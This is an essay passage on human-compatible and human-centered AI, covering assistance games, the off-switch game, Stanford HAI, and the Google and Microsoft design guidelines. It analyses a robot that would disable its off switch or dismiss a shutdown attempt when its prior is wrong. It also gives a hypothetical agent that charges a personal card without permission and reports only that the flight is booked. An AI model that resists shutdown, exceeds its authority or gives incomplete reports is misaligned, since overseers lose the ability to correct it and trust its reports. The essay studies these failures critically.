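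| P₀(s₀, θ) | The initial probabilities of states and preferences, which both players know |
| γ, between 0 and 1 | A discount that makes later rewards count for less |

Chance first picks a starting state and a value of θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the shared reward and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected total

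E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ].

The robot receives this reward but cannot calculate it, so it has to infer θ from the human's behaviour. The human gains from making that easy. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them into the game.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take this as a sign that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She does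 better to teach the robot this way whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work will therefore misread a person who is trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared instructive demonstrations with efficient ones in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, and robots learned better from the instructive ones. The "humans" were algorithms too, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well real people teach.

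The paper also proves that finding the best pair of strategies is much easier than in most games with hidden information. Since only θ is hidden from the robot, the robot needs to track only the current state and its own beliefs about θ. But the calculation assumes that a designer can program both players, which the paper concedes is "clearly infeasible in reality". It leaves for later work the question of how an actual person and robot would arrive at matching strategies.

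### The off-switch game

The programme's best-known result is about Omohundro's worry that a machine will resist being switched off. In 2015 Yudkowsky and three colleagues had tried to design a machine that wouldn't resist, but managed only one that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found that making the machine uncertain about its objective could work better.

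A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value of U is. Acting without permission, for instance by disabling its off switch, has an expected value of E[U]. Switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also defer, by proposing the action and letting the human decide. A rational human will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0, with an expected value of E[max(U, 0)].

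Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must be true of the averages, which gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
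|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot gains 4 by deferring instead of acting, which equals the harm it expects the human to prevent, so it protects its off switch.

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

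0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than the 2 from acting only if e is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the action is bad, and the match is no accident. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, deferring pays only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 95% sure of itself will defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

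Sometimes we want a machine not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch it off. For adults, they replaced the constant error rate e with a model in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and a higher β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human errs about 12% of the time when U is 10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is 1 or −1. This makes deferring look safer on important decisions. The assumption is doubtful for a hospital, where the decisions with the most at stake may also be the hardest to judge.

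In the paper's calculations, making the robot more unsure of itself strengthens its incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The robot does best when its uncertainty is accurate. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges a limit to its result, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed and then decide for itself.

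### Objections and replies

People's actions are a poor guide to their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was rational would infer that the player wanted to lose. Russell argues that machines will need much better models of how people think, including their limited memory and computing power. That is reasonable, but it moves much of the problem into psychology. A weak player who wanted to win could make the same move as a strong player who wanted to lose, and the machine needs some independent knowledge of people to tell them apart.

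*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that people adapt their behaviour to teach the robot, but many won't. A robot can mistakenly take a teacher's actions at face value, or mistakenly expect teaching from someone who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that the first mistake gives the better result in any game with a shared payoff. In the office supplies example with θ = 0.49, a teacher makes one of each, a literal robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, and the total payoff is 51. If she simply makes the two staples she prefers, a robot that expects teaching makes 90 more, and the total is about 47. Designers who don't know their users should therefore assume less cooperation than the original theory does.

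The robot's initial beliefs, or prior, may also be wrong. In the numerical example, suppose the action has a 40% chance of being bad but the robot puts it at 1%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot will calculate that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it will act. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. The robot is trying to help, but it would treat the human's attempt to switch it off as a likely mistake. If its prior rules out the truth entirely, no evidence will correct it.

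Russell acknowledges that the guarantees depend on assumptions about the prior, and says a machine may never become completely certain. The practical advice is to give it a wide range of possible preferences and make sure its confidence is justified. That dependence on the prior still seems to me the most serious objection, because the off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, and a mistake in the prior can remove the robot's reason to leave the switch alone.

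The basic game has only one human, but at the hospital, the person holding the off switch may not be the one who suffers from a bad decision. If a roster is worth +10 to the manager and −10 to the nurses, a perfectly rational manager will let it go ahead. Russell accepts that a machine serving many people must weigh their preferences against each other, including those of people who enjoy harming others or care mainly about being better off than their neighbours. For the malicious, he suggests a version of Kant's test, arguing that if everyone gave no weight to other people's welfare, nobody would get much of what they wanted. That might justify ignoring some preferences, but it can't settle an honest dispute over night shifts. Russell describes weighing people's preferences as a problem for the social sciences and moral philosophy as well as engineering.

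People's preferences also change, whereas θ stays fixed. A machine could make its job easier by gradually changing people so that they are easier to please. Russell's early answer was to have it serve the preferences they started with, which removes the incentive but would also hold people to views they had outgrown. By 2022 he treated this as an open problem. He also feared that people would let machines run everything and grow feeble, even if the machines advised against it. Mike Cooley had had a similar worry about factory workers.

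### Later work on assistance games

Researchers have since relaxed many of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the game for a robot that cannot always trust the human to be rational. Other versions cover several people at once, or people who are still discovering their own preferences. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studied a machine that must learn the shared reward while working with a partner who may not act optimally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though this uncertainty is not enough by itself.

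The programme has had much less effect on how companies build AI. In 2022 Russell expected the field to turn back from pure deep learning towards systems with explicit representations based on logic and probability. Designers could write down and inspect such a system's beliefs about human preferences. Developers instead concentrated on ever larger language models. RLHF, which they used to train these models, follows Russell's third principle because it learns from people's choices. It usually doesn't follow the second, because the system maximises a single estimate of what people want as if that estimate were the objective.

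## 2018–2019: Universities adopt the name human-centered AI

While Russell was working on *Human Compatible*, Fei-Fei Li was giving a similar name, human-centered AI, to a different project. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, was known for ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that researchers used to train AI systems to recognise objects. She directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. According to Signal's *Imagining artificial intelligence as a benevolent force* (2023), she also spent about a year and a half on leave at Google, as a vice president and chief scientist for AI in its cloud business. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute she later helped to found, says she saw businesses ranging from insurance firms to Japanese cucumber farmers adopt AI.

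In March 2018 The New York Times published Li's essay *How to make AI that’s good for people*, which Google reposted. Li worried that enthusiasm for AI was keeping people from thinking about its effects on society, and proposed an alternative with three goals, which she called "human-centered AI". The first goal was for AI to reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. A program in Li's laboratory had once captioned a photograph "a man riding a horse", though both were bronze sculptures. The second was to enhance people instead of replacing them. In surgery, software could keep track of routine tasks and guard against fatigue while the surgeon did the work that needed dexterity and judgement. The third was to let concern about AI's effects on people guide every step of its development.

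Li expected machines to take over the repetitive, error-prone and dangerous parts of jobs and leave the creative, intellectual and emotional parts to people. Language models have since made that division much less clear. Even in 2018, Li conceded that no amount of ingenuity would remove the threat to jobs, which is why she needed the third goal as well as the second.

That spring Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published an essay on Medium called *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. It began with an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots near the heart of the fetus and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan traced the figure to a British study from a decade earlier and realised that the hospital's machine had a higher resolution than the one in the study, so the spots were probably noise.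 The mistake arose because nobody had checked that measurements from one place and time still meant the same thing in another, not because anyone had built a bad algorithm. Jordan wanted a new "human-centric" branch of engineering to deal with such problems, as civil engineering had developed for bridges and buildings.

Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* (2018) summarises the essay's main distinction between three aims that people confuse when they talk about AI. Human-imitative AI tries to reproduce human intelligence. Intelligence augmentation uses computers to extend it, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure covers the networks of data, machines and people behind services such as transport and medicine. Jordan argued that imitating people should not be the main strategy for achieving the other two aims.

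Jordan and Li both wanted to put people at the centre, but they disagreed about whether machines needed to be more like people. Li thought that machines would struggle to anticipate people's needs without more human-like perception. In Jordan's ultrasound example, the hospital needed a record of where its numbers came from, not a more human-like machine. Jordan's example is more convincing for systems assembled from many parts, and Li's for machines that deal with people directly.

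### Stanford's institute

Li had been thinking about an institute since the summer of 2016. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and John Etchemendy describe a conversation they had in her driveway that summer. Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician, was then Stanford's provost and was buying the house behind hers. Li told him that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. She wanted philosophers, historians and behavioural scientists to help shape the technology, along with more women and people from underrepresented groups.

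In New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics* (2019), Li says the groundwork began in early 2017. She recruited James Landay, an HCI researcher, and Christopher Manning, who works on language and machine learning. Etchemendy became co-director after he stepped down as provost. They announced their plans in October 2018 in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), which argues that a university can take on research with "no promise of a commercial product", as physicists did when they built the Large Hadron Collider. Stanford formally launched the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence on 18 March 2019.

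Its three founding beliefs were Li's three goals, reordered so that their key words, *human*, *augment* and *intelligence*, matched the initials HAI.

| Founding belief | At the hospital | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers must study and forecast AI's human impact, and guide its development accordingly | They find out whether the assistant will cost the schedulers their jobs | Who can change the hospital's plans if the answer is yes? |
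| AI should augment human capabilities, not replace people | The assistant drafts the roster and the charge nurse decides | What if one nurse can now do the work of three? |
| AI should become as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence | The assistant recognises that a surgeon who has just lost a patient may need a lighter afternoon | Will it use that understanding for the surgeon's benefit? |

An alignment researcher would object to the last row. Understanding the staff better would make an assistant with the right goal more useful to them, but it would also help an assistant with the wrong goal get around them. The three beliefs also omit HCI's practice of testing designs on users. Landay brought that tradition to the institute, where HCI was one discipline among many.

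The institute was much larger than Russell's centre. Adams reports in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that 200 faculty members from all seven of Stanford's schools were taking part, and that the institute planned to hire at least 20 more. It had already supported about 55 research teams, including one on refugee resettlement and another on intensive care. Its distinguished fellows included Terry Winograd, Eric Horvitz and Russell, and Stanford's Center for AI Safety was to be a partner. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, chaired an advisory council made up mostly of technology executives and investors.

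The university hoped to raise more than $1 billion. Higher Ed Dive reported that the money would pay for research, events, computing power and recruitment. By March 2024 the institute had put more than $40 million into research by over 300 Stanford scholars. This figure covers only research spending, so it doesn't show how close the university came to its fundraising target. The spending was about seven times the first grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Russell's centre, which also covered five years.

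More than 900 people attended the launch. The speakers included Bill Gates, California's governor Gavin Newsom, Hoffman, Horvitz, Jeff Dean of Google and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Two others challenged the field more directly. Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019) reports that the psychologist Alison Gopnik described what children could do and AI could not, such as generalising from a few examples and gathering their own evidence. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, asked, "Who is the 'we' that is responsible?" She had found that police forces were using algorithms built on data from flawed and sometimes unlawful practices.

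### Criticism of the first faculty list

Crawford's question soon applied to the institute itself, which had declared that the designers of AI must be "broadly representative of humanity". Three days after the launch, a cybersecurity executive named Chad Loder pointed out that the institute's website listed more than 100 faculty members and none of them was Black. Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’* reports that after its reporter contacted Stanford, and before he had finished the article, the institute added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the opening. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63%. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* put the original list at 121, of whom more than 100 appeared to be white. The reporters judged largely by appearance, so these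 counts are rough, but the imbalance was too large for that to matter much.

The institute agreed that "we're not where we should be". It said diversity was a top priority in hiring its 20 new faculty members and awarding research grants, and pointed to its partnership with AI4All, a nonprofit that introduces students from underrepresented groups to AI. It also told Quartz that women made up 30% of its leadership. In December it appointed two more associate directors, including Michele Elam, a humanities professor. Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019) presents the appointments as evidence of the institute's commitment to studying AI's human impact.

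Some critics had concerns beyond the hiring. Kristian Lum, a statistician who studies algorithmic bias, told the Guardian that the oversight made her worry that the institute's other commitments were "empty PR spin" (Levin, 2019, *‘Bias deep inside the code’*). Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, told Quartz that a "movement for human-centric AI" had appeared only once the problems began to cost Silicon Valley money. She feared that it would erase the women, especially women of color, who had raised those problems years earlier.

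The new movement took its ideas about bias and augmentation from older groups, but its leaders could bring together money, famous names and a university's reputation, which those groups had mostly lacked. The faculty list was a fair test of the institute's promise, because Li had originally argued that too narrow a group was building AI. But a more representative faculty would not by itself have made the institute's systems work better for people, since even a representative team could design a hospital assistant without ever watching a nurse use it.

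### The institute since 2019

In 2020 the institute started the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which studies AI's effects on work and productivity. In 2021 it opened the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The center's researchers built HELM, a set of tests for comparing these models, and graded the models' developers on transparency.

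The institute also trained congressional aides and campaigned for a national computing resource for academics and nonprofits. It gathered support from universities and companies in 2020 and wrote a blueprint in 2021, and the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024. By then Etchemendy no longer thought a university could do the work alone. "The science has outgrown the university model of research," he said, and he proposed a shared laboratory with philanthropic and government money. His example of research that universities couldn't afford was physics, which the 2018 announcement had used to show what they could achieve without companies.

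As of December 2026, Russell Wald is the institute's executive director. Li has the title of founding director, and she and Etchemendy are senior fellows. The institute still publishes the AI Index, a regular collection of data on AI and its effects. In its latest findings, investment in AI exceeds $1 trillion. In November 2026 the institute awarded $3.5 million to seven research teams working on medicine, science, law and education. It also reported on a video system that watches intensive care patients around the clock and helps doctors notice early signs of delirium. The system resembles what Li described in 2018, when she wrote about sensors that would handle monitoring so that carers could concentrate on patients.

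### How far the name spread

At least 27 universities had set up laboratories, institutes or centres for human-centered AI by 2024, including Utrecht University in the Netherlands and the University of Technology Sydney. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 1,657 results that mentioned the approach, most from 2019 or later. The HCI researcher Yvonne Rogers titled a 2022 commentary *Human-centred AI: the new zeitgeist*.

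The list of 27 includes Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI risk research center that Russell had opened 19 months before Li's essay appeared. Human-centered AI and AI risk research had similar names but had not yet joined forces, so the list is misleading if taken at face value.

The publication figures are good evidence that the phrase caught on after 2019, but weaker evidence that researchers changed what they did. Research on AI of every kind was growing rapidly, and researchers could attach a popular phrase to work they would have done anyway. Adopting the name also committed a university to little, since researchers don't describe their own work as machine-centered.

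### What researchers studied under the name

Capel and Brereton (2023), in *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, a review for HCI's main conference, tried to find out what the phrase covered. They collected peer-reviewed work that explicitly used "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variation, and mapped its subjects. They found four clusters:

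- explaining AI systems and making them easier to interpret
- human-centered ways of designing and evaluating AI
- people and AI working as a team
- ethical AI

Capel and Brereton thought that ethical AI and research on how people interact with AI were still emerging. They also proposed their own definition, in which a human-centered system should use data to empower its users and reveal its values, biases and limitations so that people can question and contest what it does. This definition is more demanding than Stanford's beliefs because a buyer could check whether a system meets it. For example, the hospital could ask its supplier where the training data came from and how a nurse would challenge a roster.

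They tracked the label, so they would miss research that fit the idea but predated the name, such as Horvitz's LookOut, which weighed the user's attention before offering help. Tracking the label also would not show how much of this research was new. HCI researchers had already studied design, evaluation and cooperation between people and machines for decades.

Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, searched more widely, looking for "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" in the proceedings of four conferences, two on HCI and two on the ethics and social effects of AI. Two of the researchers read all 190 full papers the search found and discarded 26 that were off topic or mentioned the terms only in passing, leaving 164. These fell under six themes: governance, fairness, explainability,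 human flourishing, privacy, and security. The first three dominated, and the HCI conferences covered a wider range than the ethics conferences.

Of the 164 papers, 85 relied on qualitative methods such as interviews, workshops and user studies, whereas Silva and Oduro found that AI safety research relied on automated metrics. But the papers often described their participants poorly. Of the 103 that gave any information about participants, 59 reported gender, ten reported ethnicity and three reported income.

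None of the six themes was loss of control or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. This is partly because the search terms did not include "AI safety" or "alignment", and the search did not cover any of the main machine-learning conferences. The themes still indicate what people had in mind when they chose the human-centered label, or one of the two related labels, for their work. Tahaei and colleagues thought the emphasis on governance and fairness was too narrow to prepare anyone for AI's unforeseen consequences. They added that ordinary users may care more about their own safety and privacy than about fairness, which researchers had already studied extensively.

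## 2017–2022: Design guidelines from Google and Microsoft

Google started a group called People + AI Research (PAIR) eight months before Li's essay appeared. According to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, its founders were Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Jess Holbrook, who researched user experience (UX), or what a product is like to use. Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017) reported that the group had 12 full-time staff.

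Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, divided their work by the people it was meant to help: engineers who build AI, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might work with it, and everyday users. They called their approach "human-centered machine learning" and suggested that designers treat AI as a material. They hoped AI would lead to new kinds of interfaces, as better computer graphics had. The group's first release was two tools that let engineers look for problems in their training data.

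Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) turned this outlook into advice for designers and product managers. The group drew on academic research and on more than a hundred people in Google's product teams and the wider industry. The six chapters, each with a worksheet, cover, in order, choosing a problem, collecting data, introducing the system to users, explaining it, gathering feedback and handling errors. In 2021 the group added design patterns, case studies and a workshop kit.

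The opening chapter begins with whether a product needs AI at all, since a simple rule often works as well and is easier to debug. If it does need AI, the team decides task by task whether to automate or augment. Google PAIR recommends automating work that is dull, dangerous or too large for people, preferably when the people who do it now agree on how it should be done. It recommends augmentation when people enjoy the task, are responsible for the result or can't easily describe what they want. Stanford's founding beliefs treated augmentation as a general principle. Under Google's guidance, the hospital might automate appointment reminders but leave the roster to the charge nurse, because nurses disagree about what a fair roster is.

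### False alarms and misses

The chapter's most concrete advice is about errors. Its example is an app that suggests running routes. A false positive is a suggested run the user doesn't want, and a false negative is a run the user would have liked but never saw. Treating the two as equally bad, as teams are tempted to do, may do little harm in a running app, but a fire alarm that stays silent during a fire is far worse than one that goes off for burnt toast.

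Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital has 200 operations next month and 40 will overrun. The assistant flags the ones it predicts will overrun, so that schedulers can leave a gap after them. Its supplier can set it to flag only the clearest cases or anything doubtful.

| | Clearest cases only | Anything doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Operations flagged | 25 | 90 |
| Overruns it catches | 20 | 36 |
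| False alarms | 5 | 54 |
| Overruns it misses | 20 | 4 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 20/25 = 80% | 36/90 = 40% |
| Recall (share of overruns caught) | 20/40 = 50% | 36/40 = 90% |

If every error counts the same, flagging only the clearest cases is better, with 25 errors against 58 for flagging anything doubtful. But a false alarm leaves a room empty for half an hour, whereas a missed overrun may cancel the next patient's operation. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 5 + 20 × 5 = 105 for flagging only the clearest cases and 54 + 4 × 5 = 74 for flagging anything doubtful. Flagging anything doubtful becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

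This applies Horvitz's weighing of costs to a whole product instead of a single offer of help, and someone still has to choose the five. Google PAIR wants at least designers, product managers and engineers to take part in that choice. Its list doesn't include the patient whose operation is cancelled, although the same chapter recommends hearing from a diverse set of users early on.

The chapter then discusses goal misspecification, which brings it surprisingly close to alignment research for a handbook aimed at people who design apps. It uses "reward function" for whatever formula an AI system optimises, and asks teams to imagine what would happen to users, their families and society if the system optimised that formula perfectly. For example, a product that perfectly optimised for holding people's attention all day would probably not be good for them.

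The remedies differ, though. Google PAIR tells teams to set thresholds for when to act, such as checking the model if users of the running app reject more than 20% of its suggestions. This works when a bad objective makes the measured numbers worse. A threshold on waiting times would not catch the hospital assistant that enters patients late, because late entry makes the recorded waits shorter.

### How Microsoft arrived at 18 guidelines

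Google published the guidebook on 8 May 2019, during the main HCI conference in Glasgow, where Microsoft presented its own guidelines. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) wanted *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* to bring together 20 years of advice scattered across research papers, magazine articles and company documents. Horvitz was a co-author, and eight of the final guidelines correspond to principles in his 1999 paper.

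The researchers began with 168 candidate recommendations, which three of them sorted into 35 concepts. They discarded those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not really about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 in products of their choice. The team merged some, split others and dropped a few that they could hardly find anywhere, leaving 18.

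| Stage of use | Guidelines, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1. Show what the system can do. 2. Show how well it can do it |
| During use | 3. Choose a good moment to act or interrupt. 4. Show information that fits the current task. 5. Follow social norms. 6. Avoid reinforcing social biases |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to 7. summon, 8. dismiss and 9. correct. 10. Ask or do less when unsure what the user wants. 11. Explain why the system did what it did |
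| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions. 13. Learn from the user's behaviour. 14. Change cautiously. 15. Invite specific feedback. 16. Show how the user's actions will affect the system. 17. Offer overall controls. 18. Announce changes |

To test the list, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 people with HCI experience, mostly through mailing lists at a large software company. Each person looked for places where one feature of a popular product followed or broke each guideline. The study covered 20 products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants. Microsoft made two of the 20.

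The participants found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. They rated another 89 cases as neutral and judged that the guideline didn't apply in 106. Products were good at showing relevant information and remembering recent interactions but bad at explaining their behavior, even though researchers had studied explanation for years. One navigation app always labeled its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria.

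Participants found the guidelines on social norms and social bias the least clear. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, unless its users were "biased against fastest route". Another, who was also evaluating navigation, noticed that walkers couldn't set their own speed, so the app assumed that everyone was healthy. Amershi and colleagues suggested that teams may need more diverse evaluators to notice such problems. They then reworded nine guidelines, and 11 further experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

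*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared lists from Microsoft, Google and Apple. It found that Microsoft's was the shortest and the only one with an explicit account of how its makers had developed and evaluated it. That account shows that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognise them in many kinds of product, but not that people are better off when designers follow them.

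The method also shaped what the list contains. Amershi and colleagues kept advice that someone could check by looking at a screen. They left out Horvitz's rule for when a system should act, because whoever builds the model makes that decision, and they dropped advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning" for a similar reason. They folded "Fallback to a human where appropriate" into guideline 10, partly because they found few products that did it. They acknowledge these choices and call for designers and model developers to work together on what the list omits, which is roughly where alignment research begins.

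### Three guidelines applied to a language-model assistant

The 18 guidelines predate ChatGPT, but most apply to it fairly easily. Suppose the hospital's assistant is now a language model that staff talk to in ordinary sentences.

Under Guideline 2, the assistant should show how well it can do its job. A language model tends to sound equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, and a standing notice that it may make mistakes doesn't help a nurse judge the answer on the screen. It would help more if the assistant added that it had checked the roster for Thursday night but not this week's leave requests.

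Under guideline 10, an AI system should ask or do less when it is unsure what the user wants. If a nurse tells it to move Mrs Evans's operation to Friday and there are two patients called Evans, it should show both and wait. A language model can do this more easily than the software of 2019 could, because it can ask in plain words.

Guideline 11, on explaining why the system did what it did, is harder to check. The navigation apps of 2019 gave too few explanations, whereas a language model will produce one for anything. If the assistant says it moved the operation because the surgeon prefers mornings, that may be the real reason or only a plausible one. A designer who checks the interface will mark the guideline as followed in either case.

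### Do the guidelines improve users' experience?

The main test of the guidelines also came from Microsoft, and two of the researchers involved had helped write them. In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate survey for each of the 18 guidelines. Participants on a crowdsourcing site read short descriptions of two imaginary office products, identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. They rated both products, chose one and explained why. Half the participants read that the products worked well "most of the time", and the other half read that they "sometimes" did.

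The surveys for guidelines 2 and 16 failed. In the first, the two products differed only in whether they offered "designs you might like" or "designs you will like", and 22 of the 60 attentive participants couldn't tell them apart. In the second, the product meant to hide the effect of a click changed the button's colour, which most people took as feedback.

In the other 16 surveys, 904 of 1,043 participants, or 87%, preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 98% for explanations to 61% for showing information suited to the task. In the latter case, some people thought the software was narrowing their options or feared that it was reading their files. Many of the reasons people gave concerned control, but they disagreed about what gave them control. An email program that held back notifications while the user was busy made most people feel more in charge, but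 a few chose the other program because they wanted to decide for themselves.

Some of the answers should worry a designer. The product that broke guideline 5 gave users the blunt message "You made a mistake." Of the 18 people who preferred it, 13 liked the tone, and one said its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". In the survey on guideline 11, reading that an explanation was available was enough to raise participants' trust, even though they never saw one. Li and colleagues warn that users may trust a system too much because an explanation exists, whatever it contains.

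These results are good evidence that people like the idea of products that follow the guidelines, but weaker evidence about using such products, because no participant used one. Reading that software "sometimes worked well" is different from losing time when it fails, and Li and colleagues think this may be why the quality of the AI made so little difference to the ratings. They also left out high-stakes products such as healthcare applications, which they thought experts should evaluate instead of consumers, so the hospital would have to run its own trial with nurses over several weeks.

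### Apple and IBM

Apple added advice on machine learning to its interface guidelines for app developers. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) groups Apple's guidelines with Google's and Microsoft's as the three industry guides devoted to human-centered AI. IBM put more weight on ethics. According to UX Collective (2026), IBM's design principles for all its products cover accountability, explainability, fairness, users' rights over their data and "value alignment", and its teams also use a framework in their daily work. IBM, at least, was already using "alignment", a term AI risk researchers also used, in its guidance for designers.

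### Where the guidelines' assumptions fail for agents

By 2025 companies were selling agents that were far more capable than those Maes had defended and could plan and carry out multistep work. UXmatters' *Designing for Autonomy* (2025) lists scheduling meetings, monitoring operations and resolving issues among their tasks. The assumptions behind the 2019 guidance fit these agents less well, though some still fit better than others.

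Google and Microsoft both assumed a product with a limited set of functions. Participants in Microsoft's study tested voice assistants, the most open-ended products in it, by having them create a reminder with a due date. Even so, participants answered "does not apply" most often for voice assistants. A designer can list everything a reminder feature does, but not everything an agent could do with a web browser and a company's email account. But the assumption still holds for a great deal of AI. Google's advice to web developers, *Design AI user experiences* on web.dev, distinguishes AI that works in the background, AI with a constrained role and open-ended AI. The old guidelines suit the first two well.

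They also assumed that the developer knows the task. A team can decide that a missed overrun is five times as bad as a false alarm only if it knows that the system will schedule operations. The developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know whether a given user is booking a cinema or an operating room. A supplier that builds a hospital product on someone else's general model does know, so the assumption still holds for that supplier.

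The weakest assumption is that users will notice errors and correct them. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses the personal card saved on the booking page and reports only that the flight is booked. Because the flight is the right one, the user has no reason to look for a mistake, and an easy way to correct the agent (guideline 9) doesn't help.

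Guideline 10 wouldn't have stopped the agent either, because it covers uncertainty, and the agent was certain what the user wanted but lacked permission. Long and Chilton argue that an agent deciding whether to act or ask should consider both its certainty and the limits of its authority. Overall controls (guideline 17) could have helped if the user had barred the personal card in advance, but few people would think to do that before an agent had first surprised them. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often agents do this.

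The assumption holds better where the agent must show its work before it takes effect, as when a nurse reads a draft message before it goes to a patient. Google's guidebook already recommended letting users preview, test, edit or undo whatever the AI automates. Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, applies the same idea to agents and calls for interfaces that help people avoid errors while the AI plans and acts, as well as when they judge the result. These checks take time, and if a nurse has to approve every step in making a roster, the agent may save her no time.

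### How the companies revised their guidance

Demand for the old guidance grew when generative AI arrived. UX Collective reports that traffic to Google's guidebook rose by 560% between February and August 2023. Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, describe PAIR's shift toward studying how people write prompts and building tools for designers to try out language models. At Google's 2024 developer conference, *People-centered AI* presented a recently updated guidebook as practical help for teams building generative products.

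Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces five principles from the revised version. One is that teams should find out which tasks users are willing to delegate and leave the rest under users' control. Another is that people may use a product for tasks its makers didn't expect, so the principles no longer assume that a product has a fixed set of uses. The principles also treat safety as work that continues after release, and describe a "bidirectional feedback loop" in which AI learns from users while users change how they work. These are sensible responses to agents, but they are harder to apply than the 2019 guidelines because a team can't check whether it has chosen "the appropriate level of user autonomy" in the same way that it can check whether its product has an undo button.

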